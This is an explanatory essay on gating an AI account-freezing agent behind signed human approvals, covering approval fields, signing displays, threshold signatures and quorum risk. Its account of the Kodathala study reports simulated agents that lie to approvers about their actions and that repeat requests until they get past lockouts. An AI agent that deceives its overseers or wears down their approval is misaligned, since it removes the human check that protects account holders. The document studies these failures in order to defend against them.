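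The researchers assembled 257 warrants and similar orders from public court records, altered account identifiers in many of them, and tested WarrInt on the documents as both digital files and scanned printouts. It missed 3 of 640 altered identifiers. In each affected document it flagged another copy of the same identifier, so a careful analyst would probably have noticed the alteration.

False alarms were more common, averaging about two per scanned page. In a sample of 100 scanned documents with at least one false alarm, 20 had one on an account identifier, where an analyst is most likely to worry. Nobody has yet tested whether busy staff would use the highlights well. The system also needs signing keys for judges. The Justice Department already gives every federal prosecutor a card with a key pair, but the courts have no equivalent, so judges can't sign warrants digitally.

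Three senators tried to change this by law. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021* (2021), would have given the government's standards institute two years to propose a signature standard. Starting six years after the courts adopted the standard, it would have barred federal judges from issuing wiretap orders, search warrants and many other orders without a digital signature, with some exceptions. The bill's findings cite a precedent in subpoenas from the federal cybersecurity agency, which already need a cryptographic signature and which recipients must treat as invalid without one. The Senate referred the bill to a committee on the day it was introduced. ProPublica's *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021* (2021) lists no later action, and the bill lapsed with that Congress.

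The European Union has gone further in law. Ukani and colleagues describe its e-Evidence Regulation, due to apply from 18 August 2026, which allows a magistrate to digitally sign an order to a company in another member state. By February 2026, only five of the 27 member states had met their legal obligations.

The ministry's approvals would have the advantage of being digital from the beginning. The signature can cover the whole approval as long as nobody needs to edit it afterwards, so a clerk would assign the case number before the commissioner signs and keep later notes in a separate record.

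### The fields of an approval

A judge can write "freeze the suspect's account" and rely on the bank to work out the rest, but the gate needs each part of the order in a separate field with a fixed meaning. The approval for account 4471 might contain the following fields (the statute and account holder are invented).

| Field | Entry in the example | Why the gate or a court needs it |
|---|---|---|
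| Action | Block outgoing payments | The ministry could otherwise use the approval to seize the money |
| Target | Account 4471, held by A. Novak | The ministry could otherwise choose the account after the commissioner signs |
| System and model version | Interior ministry freeze agent, version 3.2 | Another agency, or an untested new model, could otherwise use the approval |
| Legal basis | Account Freezing Act, section 12; case 318; hashes of the evidence file and the commissioner's reasons | A court can check the power used and the evidence behind the decision |
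| Limits | Rent of up to €900 a month to account 8820 and €200 a week for living costs stay available | The freeze would otherwise stop every payment |
| Start | 7 December 2026, 09:00 UTC | The ministry could otherwise act before the commissioner intended |
| Expiry | 6 January 2027, 09:00 UTC | The freeze would otherwise last until someone remembered to lift it |
| One-time number | A long random number | The ministry could otherwise use one approval for several freezes |

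"Expiry" could mean the ministry's deadline for starting the freeze or the time the freeze ends. Under the first reading, the ministry could start a 30-day freeze on 5 January and keep the account blocked into February. The law should define expiry as the end of the freeze, so that the bank unfreezes the account on 6 January whatever the ministry has done.

The model version matters more when an approval leaves the agent some choice than when it names a single account. If the commissioner has agreed that version 3.2 may pick which of ten accounts to freeze, the ministry should not be able to substitute version 4 without asking. The bank can compare the version in the approval with the version the ministry reports, but it can't see which model is running. Checking that would require a signed statement from the ministry's hardware.

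Researchers designing approvals for commercial agents have chosen similar fields. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, describe a record that includes the tool, its inputs, everyone the action would affect, the agent, and the issue and expiry times. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes that a person sign a mandate naming an agent's key, the services it may use, the actions it may take and an expiry date. The agent can do routine work under the mandate, but each high-risk action needs its own separate approval. Ganesan has not built the full design.

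Neither record has a field for the legal basis. A company's employee can approve a payment because the company allows it, but a commissioner has only the powers that a statute grants. If the approval cites section 12 and that section covers only organised crime, the account holder's lawyer can see at once that it did not give the commissioner the power to freeze an account over unpaid tax.

### One standard form

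Two programs can write the same approval in different ways. One might put the target before the action, add a space after each comma, or write €900 as 900.00. A person would read these versions as the same approval, but each has a different hash, so a signature on one won't verify for the others.

This would cause no trouble if the bank always received the exact characters that the commissioner signed. But the ministry's software may store the approval in a database and write it out again later, and a different supplier may have written the bank's software. All the software involved therefore needs the same rules for turning the fields into text. Kodathala and colleagues use RFC 8785, a published standard that fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and the format of numbers. They also standardise some values, for example by putting email addresses in lower case.

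Small departures from the standard form can change the hash. An examination of Microsoft's design for agent approvals found that it writes decimal numbers in the style of one programming language instead of the standard form. Three of the five sample numbers would have produced a different hash in software written in another language. The error is safe in one sense, because the check refuses a genuine approval rather than accepting a false one. But a commissioner whose valid orders keep failing might conclude that the gate is broken and press for a way around it. Using whole cents avoids the problem, so the limit on Novak's rent could be written as 90000 cents.

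The toy RSA keys from earlier show what happens when someone changes the account number. The toy hash is the remainder after dividing the account number by 33, so account 4471 has the hash 16. The commissioner's device raises 16 to the power 7 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 25, is the signature. If an official changes the account in the approval to 4417 but keeps the signature, the gate raises 25 to the power 3, which gives 15,625, and divides by 33. The remainder is 16, but account 4417 has the hash 28, so the gate refuses the approval.

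Someone could easily cheat the toy hash by substituting account 4504, which also gives 16. A real system would apply a function such as SHA-256 to the whole approval, including the rent limit and the expiry date.

### What the signer sees

All these checks protect the text that the commissioner's device signed, but they do not establish that the commissioner read the same text. Many people sign with a passkey, a private key that stays on a phone or other device and works only after the owner unlocks it, for example with a fingerprint. As Kodathala and colleagues point out, the device does not display what it is signing, so the user sees whatever the web page shows. Security engineers' rule for this problem, "what you see is what you sign", requires a display that is not controlled by anyone with an interest in deceiving the signer.

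European payment law contains a version of the rule. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), customers paying online must normally see the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment works only for that amount and payee, and changing either invalidates it. The payment company may accept each code only once and must protect what the customer sees from tampering at every stage. EU governments approved a reform of payment law in April 2026 that also covers strong authentication, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026).

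The regulation also lets a customer approve a batch of payments with one code, which must be specific to the total amount and to the payees. Someone pointed out in a question to the European Banking Authority that a batch can contain too many payments for the customer to be aware of every payee. The ministry could create the same problem by asking for one signature on 400 freezes. Even if the screen listed every account correctly, the commissioner could not realistically consider each one. A legal limit on the number of accounts per approval would deal with this better than a longer screen.

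The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, shows how costly a false display can be. Bybit kept much of its ether, a digital currency, in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay offline, and several people had to sign before any of it could move. According to Xataka On's *A Group of North Korean Hackers Pulled Off the Biggest Crypto Robbery*, chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer on 21 February 2025. About half an hour later, according to The Star's *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025), the chief financial officer called Zhou to say hackers had got in.

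North Korean hackers tampered with the outside software that Bybit used to display and sign transfers. They didn't need to forge signatures, because Bybit's executives saw a legitimate transaction and unknowingly signed a different one that gave the attackers control of the wallet. The Block quotes Bybit as saying the attack "masked the signing interface". The attackers stole about $1.5 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time.

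The executives had another chance to notice the problem on the hardware device that held the keys, but an investigator quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says they approved the transaction without verifying its full details there. Having several executives approve it did not help either, because they all relied on the same software. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* adds that Bybit had kept using that software although it knew the software conflicted with another of its security services.

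The same could happen to a commissioner who reads requests in the ministry's case-management system, so the separate signing device needs its own display that the ministry does not maintain. The display also has to be readable, because a commissioner who sees computer code on the device and a clear summary on the ministry's website will probably rely on the summary.

### A display built from the command

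Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that makes such a display from the command itself. The agent sends its command to the gateway, which runs on a separate computer and holds the credentials needed to act. The gateway puts the command into standard form, computes its hash and stores it. If the action needs approval, the gateway sends a card to the user's phone without passing it through the agent. The card lists each input to the command and everyone it would affect. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.

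If the user agrees, the phone signs a message that contains the hash and a one-time number. The gateway checks the signature and then runs the command it stored earlier. If the agent has since sent a version with different inputs, the gateway refuses it. The researchers used a proof tool to verify that the system runs only what the user approved, and at most once. The proof that the user approved the action depends on three assumptions: the user decides from the card, not the agent's explanation; nobody else can register a key in the user's name; and the page on the phone shows the card that matches the hash.

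In a test of what the card adds, 15 current language models acted as approvers. They judged 23 bad requests, in which the command departed from the user's task, and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30 per cent of the bad requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98 per cent when they saw the card. Every model improved, and even the weakest caught 90 per cent with the card. The card helps because an agent's description can leave out the detail that should alarm the approver, and even a careful approver can't find a detail that was left out.

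The study tested language models rather than people, so the 98 per cent does not estimate how well a commissioner would do. Unlike a language model, a commissioner could get bored after dozens of files. The researchers also wrote all 34 requests themselves. The card made the models refuse 16 per cent of the harmless requests, compared with none before. Most of those refusals were caused by placeholder text used instead of real message bodies, and excluding these refusals would reduce the figure to about 2 per cent.

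In their simulations, the card's effect depended on how the approver used it. They replayed a standard set of attacks on agents and had the agent lie about what it was doing. When a simulated approver compared the card with the task, 3 per cent of the attacks succeeded, against 54 per cent when the approver had only the agent's account. The card made no difference with a simulated approver who believed the agent whenever its explanation was on the screen. When the researchers removed the explanation, the success rate fell to 5 per cent.

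In another simulation, 20 per cent of attacks got through when the approver saw only the payee and the amount, compared with 6 per cent when the approver saw the full card. The simulation used assumed error rates for the approver, but the direction of the result makes sense. The payee and the amount cover most of what matters in a payment, while a freeze also has a duration, exceptions and a legal basis.

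For the ministry, the card should show all eight fields, with the agent's summary on a separate page. The bank could supply the account holder's name, because few commissioners would notice that account 4471 had become 4417. The signature should cover both the name and the number. Kodathala and colleagues found that a sample card in Google's payment protocol for agents shows the payee's name while the approval depends on an identifier, so two payees can look the same.

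### "Associates of the suspect"

So far the commissioner has signed for one numbered account, but orders are often broader. Suppose the ministry asks to freeze "account 4471 and any account held by associates of the suspect", and the gate then receives a command to freeze account 5120, which belongs to Novak's sister. Lawyers could dispute whether she counts as an associate, but the gate has to accept or refuse the command before a court can settle the question.

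The phrase might cover Novak's sister, his business partner, everyone he has exchanged money with, or some of the people they have exchanged money with. If he has exchanged money with 40 people and each of them has exchanged money with 40 others, there are 40 people in direct contact with him and up to 1,600 one step further away.

One solution is to let an AI model decide which accounts to freeze. If the ministry's agent did this, the commissioner's signature would be valid for whichever accounts the agent chose, and requiring outside approval would lose most of its purpose. A separate model at the bank would be more independent, but the commissioner still couldn't tell from the signed text which accounts would be frozen.

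Another option is to replace the phrase with a rule that a program can check, such as "every account that received at least €5,000 from account 4471 in the past 90 days". The bank can apply this exactly to its own customers. But the rule would also freeze the account of a garage that had repaired Novak's van, and miss a partner he paid in cash. Lowering the threshold would freeze more accounts like the garage's and still miss the partner.

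For freezes, a list of named accounts is better than either. The agent can suggest people and give reasons for each, and the commissioner can strike out the sister and sign for the rest. Kodathala and colleagues apply a similar principle when a user allows an agent to repeat an action: the permission may leave the amount open up to a cap, but never the account or the recipient. Lists also make delegation easier to control. Ganesan would let an agent pass part of its authority to a second agent only if the second mandate is narrower. A program can check this when the mandates list accounts, by verifying that the second agent's three accounts are among the first agent's five, but it can't verify that "close contacts" is narrower than "associates".

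The drawback is delay. Novak might move €50,000 to a friend's account after the commissioner signs but before the freeze takes effect, and nobody could have put that account on the list. The limits field could allow for this with a narrow rule: the bank may also freeze up to three accounts that received at least €5,000 from 4471 in the preceding 24 hours, for 48 hours each, while the commissioner considers them individually. Every term in that rule is a number the bank can check, and the commissioner can see the worst case before signing.

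Even narrow rules of this kind should be rare, because they multiply the effect of a mistake. In one simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, an approver accepted 30 per cent of requests without reading them. Attacks that tried to extend an earlier approval succeeded 30 per cent of the time when the approver had to judge each action separately, and 70 per cent when the approver could grant a standing permission.

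Some legal terms, such as "necessary" and "proportionate", should never reach the gate. Whether a freeze meets them depends on the strength of the evidence, the harm to the family and what else the police could do. The commissioner has to weigh those before signing, and the approval then records the outcome as an account, an amount and a date. If the commissioner thinks 30 days is disproportionate but 10 is not, they should change the expiry date rather than tell the agent to act "proportionately", which would return the decision to the ministry.

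### A perfect signature on a careless decision

A tired, deferential or busy commissioner can still sign a clear, complete and truthful card without thinking about it, and a critic could say that this is the main danger. The signature might even make things worse, if bank staff who used to query odd orders start treating a successful check as proof that the order is sound.

The researchers do not claim to solve this problem. Ukani and colleagues say WarrInt does not address officers who mislead judges or judges who misuse their authority. Kodathala and colleagues likewise do not try to stop a person who knowingly approves a harmful action that the card describes truthfully. The critic is right that no signature scheme can detect whether a judge was paying attention.

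Judges sign paper orders carelessly too, and the digital version limits the damage. A careless signature on the example approval freezes one account for 30 days and leaves money for rent, while one on a vague order lets the ministry decide how far to go. The digital version also leaves better evidence, because the approval contains the hash of the evidence file and the ministry can't add a more convincing document after Novak complains. His lawyer can ask why the commissioner signed when page 3 of the file showed that the suspicious transfers came from the sale of a flat. The commissioner would struggle to claim to have approved a different order, although the signature proves only what the device signed, which is what the commissioner saw only if the display was honest.

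Procedure can make careless approval less likely. In Britain, a refusal requires written reasons, which makes refusing more work than approving. The ministry's law could also require a few sentences of reasons for every approval, and the signing device could stay locked until the commissioner had written them. Some commissioners would paste in the same sentences each time, but an inspector could easily spot this.

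The number of requests matters too. The gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues allows only one pending request per session and locks out an agent after three refusals, but an agent that kept asking still succeeded in 45 to 60 per cent of their simulated trials. They also simulated an approver who tires with each request, and asking about every action did slightly worse than asking only about amounts and new payees. This result depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, so it only weakly supports keeping the list of designated tasks short.

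A commissioner's office could also use a language model as a second reader. The 98 per cent result suggests a model would be good at noticing mismatches, such as a file that concerns account 4471 and a command that names 4417. It would be much less useful for judging whether the suspicion is reasonable, and a commissioner who relied on it would be letting one AI system approve the work of another. The model should therefore be able to object but not to sign.

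The office could measure carelessness directly by mixing in deliberately flawed requests that target accounts that do not exist. The file might contain evidence about a different person, or the summary might contradict the bank records. If commissioners signed three out of ten such requests, the office would know that they were not checking carefully enough.

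## Dividing the power to sign among several people

A single commissioner may sign carelessly, take a bribe, fall ill or lose the signing device. Parliament can reduce these risks by giving a group the power to sign and requiring a minimum number of its members, called the threshold, to agree. Similarly, to launch an American Minuteman missile, two officers must turn separate keys at the same moment, in keyholes too far apart for one person to reach both.

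Physical locks become impractical in larger groups. Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* cites a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys, because for every possible group of five there must be a lock that none of them can open. The paper proposes a method that uses school algebra instead of locks.

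### Splitting a secret number

It takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose three commissioners want to split the secret number 5 so that any two of them can recover it. A person they trust, called the dealer, picks a random slope, here 3, which gives the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0. Commissioners 1, 2 and 3 receive the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. These heights are the key shares.

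Commissioners 1 and 3 can recover the secret without commissioner 2. The line rises from 8 at x = 1 to 14 at x = 3, or 3 per step, so its value at x = 0, which is the secret, is 8 − 3 = 5.

With ordinary numbers, a single share would reveal something about the secret. If commissioner 1 knew that the slope was positive, for instance, he or she could work out that the secret was less than 8. Shamir therefore keeps only remainders after division by a prime number, here 17. Commissioner 1 now learns nothing about the secret from the 8. A secret of 0 would fit a slope of 8, and a secret of 12 would fit a slope of 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 are equally likely, and a thief with only one share could not narrow them down even with unlimited computing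 power.

The recovery can also be written as a weighted sum, which will be useful for signing. Commissioner 1's weight is 3/(3 − 1), and commissioner 3's is 1/(1 − 3). In this arithmetic, dividing by 2 means multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 leaves a remainder of 1, so the weights are 10 and 8. The weighted sum is then 10 × 8 + 8 × 14 = 192, which leaves a remainder of 5.

For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola, because three points determine a parabola. Each time the threshold rises by one, the equation gains one more power of x.

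### Why nobody should put the key back together

Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share of the signing key. A machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The machine briefly holds the complete key, so anyone who has tampered with the machine can copy the key and sign alone from then on. If the ministry supplied the machine, the commissioners could lose control of the key the first time they used the machine.

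*Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how to avoid this. Each holder uses their share to compute part of the signature, and someone combines these parts instead of the shares.

In the earlier toy RSA example, the commissioner's private key was 7, the hash of the order was 4, and the signature was 16. Suppose three commissioners instead hold the numbers 6, 8 and 13, which add up to 27. With this key, adding 20 to the exponent doesn't change the result, so 27 works as well as 7. Each commissioner raises 4 to the power of their own number and divides by 33, which gives the remainders 4, 31 and 31. Multiplying these gives 3,844, and dividing that by 33 leaves 16, the same signature as before, although no device has held the key.

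All three commissioners have to take part in this version, so one commissioner's holiday would stop every freeze.

### A signature in two rounds

FROST lets any group of signers that reaches the threshold sign without the others. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues set out the full procedure in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, the family that includes Ed25519, so a gate that can check ordinary Ed25519 signatures can also check these.

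The commissioners first need shares of a private key. A dealer can create them as above, but would know the whole key and could keep a copy, so the ministry must not be the dealer. The commissioners can also create the shares without a dealer, so that nobody ever knows the whole key. Each picks a random line, keeps one point on it and sends a different one to each colleague, then adds up the points they hold. If their lines are 1 + 4x, 9 + 6x and 12 + 10x, the sum is 22 + 20x, which becomes 5 + 3x when each number is replaced by its remainder after division by 17. The key is therefore 5, and the shares are again 8, 11 and 14.

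In the following example, commissioners 1 and 3 sign. The public values are the remainders when powers of 8 are divided by 103. These remainders repeat every 17 powers, so the exponents follow the same arithmetic as the shares. The sign ^ means "to the power of", and the hash outputs are invented.

1. The private key is s = 5, and the public key is P = 8^s. Since 8^5 leaves 14, the bank stores 14.
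2. In round one, each signer's device picks two secret random numbers, a and b, and sends out the commitments A = 8^a and B = 8^b. These fix the choice of a and b without revealing them.
3. In round two, a coordinator, which can be an ordinary server, sends both signers the approval and all the commitments.
4. The devices compute a binding factor u for each signer by hashing the public key, the approval, all the commitments and the signer's number. They combine the commitments into R = A₁ × B₁^u₁ × A₃ × B₃^u₃, which leaves 23.
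5. They hash R, the public key and the approval to get the challenge c, here 2.
6. Each signer returns a partial signature, z = a + b × u + w × (key share) × c, where w is the signer's weight. For commissioner 1 this is 3 + 7 × 9 + 10 × 8 × 2 = 226, which leaves 5 after division by 17.
7. The coordinator adds the partial signatures. The sum is 5 + 16 = 21, which leaves 4, so the finished signature is the pair R = 23 and z = 4.
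8. The gate recomputes c and checks that 8^z = R × P^c. On the left, 8^4 = 4,096, which leaves 79 after division by 103. On the right, 23 × 14^2 = 4,508, which also leaves 79, so the signature is valid.

| | Commissioner 1 | Commissioner 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Key share | 8 | 14 |
| Weight w | 10 | 8 |
| Random numbers a and b | 3 and 7 | 6 and 12 |
| Commitments A and B | 100 and 72 | 9 and 81 |
| Binding factor u | 9 | 2 |
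| Partial signature z | 5 | 16 |

The check succeeds because the weighted shares add up to 5, as they did in Shamir's recovery. The total z is therefore what a single signer with the key 5 would have computed. The random numbers hide each share inside its partial signature. Each device must delete its random numbers after one use, because reusing them can let other participants work out the key. The binding factors tie each partial signature to one approval and one set of commitments, which blocks a forgery attack that worked against earlier schemes.

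The coordinator never sees a key share, and even a dishonest coordinator cannot forge a signature unless enough signers help. The ministry's own server could therefore coordinate the signing without being able to sign. It could still stop the process. So could a single signer, because everyone who starts a signing session has to finish it correctly. If one commissioner's device sends a faulty partial signature, the coordinator can identify the device and start again with another commissioner. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check what they are signing, so each commissioner still needs a separate display.

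### Counting separate signatures

The gate could instead hold an ordinary public key for each commissioner and count the valid signatures. Boneh and Komlo call this the trivial scheme in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* and note that it is widely used, for example to protect bitcoin. The gate must count each commissioner only once, or one person could supply several of the required signatures.

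The main disadvantage is that the approval grows with every signer. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes and a public key takes 32. If the law required three of five commissioners to sign, each approval would carry 192 bytes of signatures instead of 64, and the bank would store 160 bytes of keys instead of 32. A bank would not notice the difference, but it matters more on a public ledger that thousands of computers copy, or in a chip with very little memory.

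Separate signatures are also easier to set up and use. Each commissioner's device creates its own key, with no dealer and no joint ceremony. One commissioner can sign in the evening and another the next morning, whereas FROST needs two rounds of messages among a fixed set of signers. The method works with any signature scheme, including those designed to resist quantum computers.

Replacing a commissioner is less straightforward. With separate keys, the bank has to delete one public key and add another, and it must be sure the instruction is genuine. With a shared key, the commissioners can issue new shares of the same secret, and the bank changes nothing. For example, they could move from the line 5 + 3x to 5 + 9x, whose shares are 14, 6 and 15. Combining an old share with a new one gives the wrong secret, so commissioner 1's old 8 and commissioner 3's new 15 give 13 instead of 5.

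But two retired commissioners who had kept their old shares could still recover the 5 and sign valid approvals, because the bank's public key has not changed. The scheme relies on people destroying their old shares, and nobody outside can verify that they have. With separate keys, a retired commissioner's device becomes useless as soon as the bank deletes the matching public key.

FROST is also less settled. Connolly and colleagues published it as an informational document, not a formal standard. In January 2026 NIST opened a call for threshold schemes, which *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes as a way to gather reference material. NIST reports that by October teams had submitted 60 preview write-ups, including one for FROST. The teams have yet to submit the full packages, with code and test results.

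Separate signatures are better for a panel of five and a gate at a bank. A shared key makes more sense where replacing a public key is difficult, for example if the manufacturer has built it into a chip.

### Who signed the order?

The finished FROST signature in the example is the pair 23 and 4. It doesn't show that commissioners 1 and 3 signed, or even that there were two signers. Boneh and Komlo call such schemes private. A company might want this for its web servers, to hide how many machines an attacker would have to break into.

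A judicial order should identify its signers. Novak's lawyer may need to know whether each commissioner held office on the day of signing, or whether one of them owns shares in a competitor of Novak's business. An inspector may want to know whether the same two commissioners signed every freeze against opposition donors. The decision-maker's identity also matters in British law. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires ministers to personally take decisions to issue interception warrants. A minister can take a refusal to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner only if someone other than that Commissioner made it.

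The commissioners' office could keep a log of who took part, but even a log of partial signatures would not settle a dispute, because any two of the three commissioners can work out the third one's share. Commissioners 1 and 3 know two points on the line, so they can calculate that its height at x = 2 is 11. They could then produce a partial signature that appeared to come from commissioner 2.

In an accountable threshold scheme, as Boneh and Komlo define it, the signature identifies everyone who took part, and a group large enough to sign cannot frame anyone else. Separate signatures meet this definition because each commissioner has an independent key. More advanced schemes meet it with a much shorter signature.

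One argument for keeping the signers' names from the public is that a criminal group might threaten the commissioners who froze its accounts. Another is that naming three signers out of five reveals which two did not sign, and a government could hold that against those two when their terms come up for renewal.

Boneh and Komlo's own scheme, TAPS, is a compromise. In outline, the signers produce an accountable signature, encrypt it, and attach a mathematical proof that the encrypted text contains a valid signature. The bank can check the proof without learning who signed, but anyone with a separate tracing key can decrypt the signature and identify the signers. With five commissioners, one version would need about 770 bytes (24 components, assuming 32 bytes each), so size would not be an obstacle.

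Someone other than the ministry would have to hold the tracing key. It could be the court that hears challenges to freezes, or several institutions could share the key. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2024) criticizes TAPS for assuming an honest tracer and an honest combiner, the party that assembles the signature. A tracer who looked up names for a friend in government would break that assumption. For most freezes, it would be simpler to use separate signatures and show the names only to the bank, the account holder and the courts.

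### Requiring both the minister and the commissioners

Suppose parliament wants a stricter version of the British double lock for the freezing agent, in which the minister and at least two of three commissioners must sign, instead of the minister and one commissioner.

If each of the four people held one share of a key with a threshold of three, the three commissioners could sign without the minister. The gate would accept their signature because any three shares are enough. A threshold of four would require the minister to take part, but any one person's absence would then block every freeze.

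Shamir suggested giving some people more shares than others. In his example, a company president with three shares can sign cheques alone, while an ordinary executive with one share needs two colleagues to sign too. This works for the double lock if the minister holds two shares, each commissioner holds one, and the threshold is four. The minister and two commissioners then have the four shares they need, while the three commissioners without the minister, or the minister with only one commissioner, have three.

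But extra shares cannot express every rule. Suppose the law required two of three judges (A, B and C) and two of three members of a parliamentary panel (X, Y and Z). The groups ABXY and ACXZ should then be able to sign, but ABCX and AXYZ should not. Together, the two permitted groups contain A and X twice and everyone else once, and so do the two forbidden groups. Both pairs therefore hold the same total number of shares, however the dealer distributes them. If both permitted groups reach the threshold, at least one forbidden group must reach it too.

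The gate can avoid this problem by checking each institution separately. For the double lock, it would accept a freeze only if both of these conditions hold:

- The minister's signature on the order is valid.
- At least two different commissioners have validly signed the order together with the minister's signature.

Including the minister's signature in the text that the commissioners sign preserves the British sequence, because the commissioners can't sign until the minister has. Brandão and colleagues describe a similar rule, which requires one signature from each of three groups with different roles. Brandão and Peralta invite proposals for such rules as well as for simple thresholds, as long as adding a person to a valid set of signers never makes it invalid.

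The minister's signature makes the minister answerable for the freeze and stops the commissioners, or someone who has stolen their keys, from freezing accounts on their own. It does not restrain the ministry, which can always obtain it, so only the two commissioners protect against a ministry that means to break the rules.

### How many of five?

A higher threshold makes approvals harder to forge but slows legitimate ones. Suppose there are five commissioners, each reachable on a given day with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three are reachable is 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1², or 7.3 per cent, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three people from five. The chance is 32.8 per cent for exactly four and 59.0 per cent for all five. At least three, enough to meet a threshold of three, are therefore reachable 99.1 per cent of the time. If the ministry made 1,000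 requests a year, about 9 would have to wait, compared with 100 if it depended on one commissioner and about 410 if all five had to sign.

The same calculation works for theft. Suppose a thief obtains each commissioner's share during a year with probability 0.05, again independently.

| Signatures required | Enough commissioners reachable | Enough shares stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Single commissioner | 90% | 5% |
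| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

A three-of-five quorum is easier to reach than a single commissioner and about 40 times less likely to fall to a thief. It also survives the permanent loss of two shares, while a five-of-five key becomes unusable if one commissioner loses a share. The most worrying row is one of five, where any commissioner on duty can approve a request alone, so a thief has five chances to steal a working key.

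Adding people without raising the threshold also increases the risk of theft. With nine commissioners and a threshold of three, the risk rises from 0.12 to 0.84 per cent. Brandão and colleagues warn that a higher threshold does not automatically improve security, since more shares give an attacker more targets.

Issuing new shares regularly reduces the risk further, because a thief then has to collect three from the same period. If the commissioners replaced their shares every month, the yearly risk for three of five would fall to about 0.001 per cent, as long as a thief who copied one share did not keep access to the device that held it.

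If the minister is also reachable with probability 0.9, the chance of reaching the minister and at least two of the three commissioners, as the double lock requires, is 87.5 per cent. A dishonest ministry already has the minister's signature, so it would need to steal only two commissioners' keys, and the chance of obtaining at least two is 0.7 per cent. An outsider would also have to steal the minister's key, which reduces the chance to 0.04 per cent.

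A group protects less well against carelessness, especially if the ministry can choose whom to ask. Suppose each commissioner would sign three flawed requests out of ten. If the office assigns each request to three commissioners and all of them must sign, a flawed request gets through 2.7 per cent of the time. This rises to 16 per cent if the ministry can try all five until it has three signatures, and to 83 per cent if it can ask all five and needs only one. In FROST, a coordinating server chooses the signers. The ministry could run this server without being able to forge signatures, but the commissioners' office should run it so that the ministry can't choose who signs. The office should also assign the signers if commissioners issue separate signatures.

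### When the holders are not independent

All these figures assume that what happens to one commissioner does not affect the others. Brandão and colleagues distinguish independent compromises from common ones, in which a single weakness exposes several holders. They list things an organisation can vary to prevent common compromises, including operating systems, suppliers, locations and processor designs.

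Even a small risk shared by all the signers can outweigh their separate risks. Suppose all five commissioners use the same model of signing device, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone finds a flaw that exposes every key. The risk when three of five signatures are required then rises from 0.12 to 1.1 per cent. Requiring all five would reduce it only to 1.0 per cent and would cause long delays. Buying different models of device would reduce the risk far more, and after the Bybit theft it would be wise to vary the display software too.

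A shared office affects availability in the same way. If all five commissioners work in one building, and a power cut or security alert closes it on 2 per cent of days, the chance that at least three are available to sign falls from 99.1 to 97.2 per cent. About 28 in every 1,000 requests are then delayed, about 20 of them because the building is closed.

Reliance on shared information is harder to notice. If the ministry's agent writes one summary and all the commissioners rely on it, an omission misleads them all, and the 2.7 per cent above could be close to 100 per cent. The office could ask one commissioner in each group to work only from the original evidence.

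Who appoints the commissioners matters most when the threat comes from the government. If approval takes three of five signatures, a minister who appoints all five commissioners doesn't need to steal keys, because three loyal appointees can sign whatever the ministry sends. This is also harder to detect than theft, because the commissioners are signing with their own keys.

If three of five people must sign, any three can approve a freeze or block one by refusing. No single employer, building, supplier or appointing authority should therefore account for more than two of the five. This requires at least three device suppliers, because with only two, one would have made at least three of the devices. The country's senior judge might appoint two commissioners, parliament two and the bar association one. But if the governing party controls parliament's choices and the justice minister selects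 the senior judge, four of the five commissioners owe their posts to the same government.

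## Signature schemes and the move to post-quantum cryptography

The gate accepts any approval with a valid signature, so it fails if anyone but the commissioners can produce one. An attacker might not need to steal their private key, because it can be computed from a weak public key. An attacker can break the toy RSA key by simple factoring, and can find the toy FROST private key by trying powers of 8 until one leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 103. The fifth power does, so the private key is 5, and the attacker has found it without seeing any of the shares the commissioners hold.

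Real keys are safe only because the numbers are far too large for this. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring. Ed25519 and FROST rely on a problem like the one with powers of 8, but with points on an elliptic curve instead of remainders. Most signatures in use today depend on one of these two problems, and a large quantum computer could solve both. Longer keys would not help, according to the US National Security Agency's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024). Nobody is known to have such a computer, but *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a White House memorandum to US agencies, warns that one may arrive in the coming decade and that its owner could impersonate devices, systems and people.

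Post-quantum schemes run on ordinary computers but use mathematics that researchers believe a quantum computer cannot break either.

### The warnings of December 2026

Quantum computers are no longer the only concern for cryptography. On 2 December 2026, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the three US agencies that lead on cybersecurity, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but on the same day the NSA (2026) told the owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum schemes.

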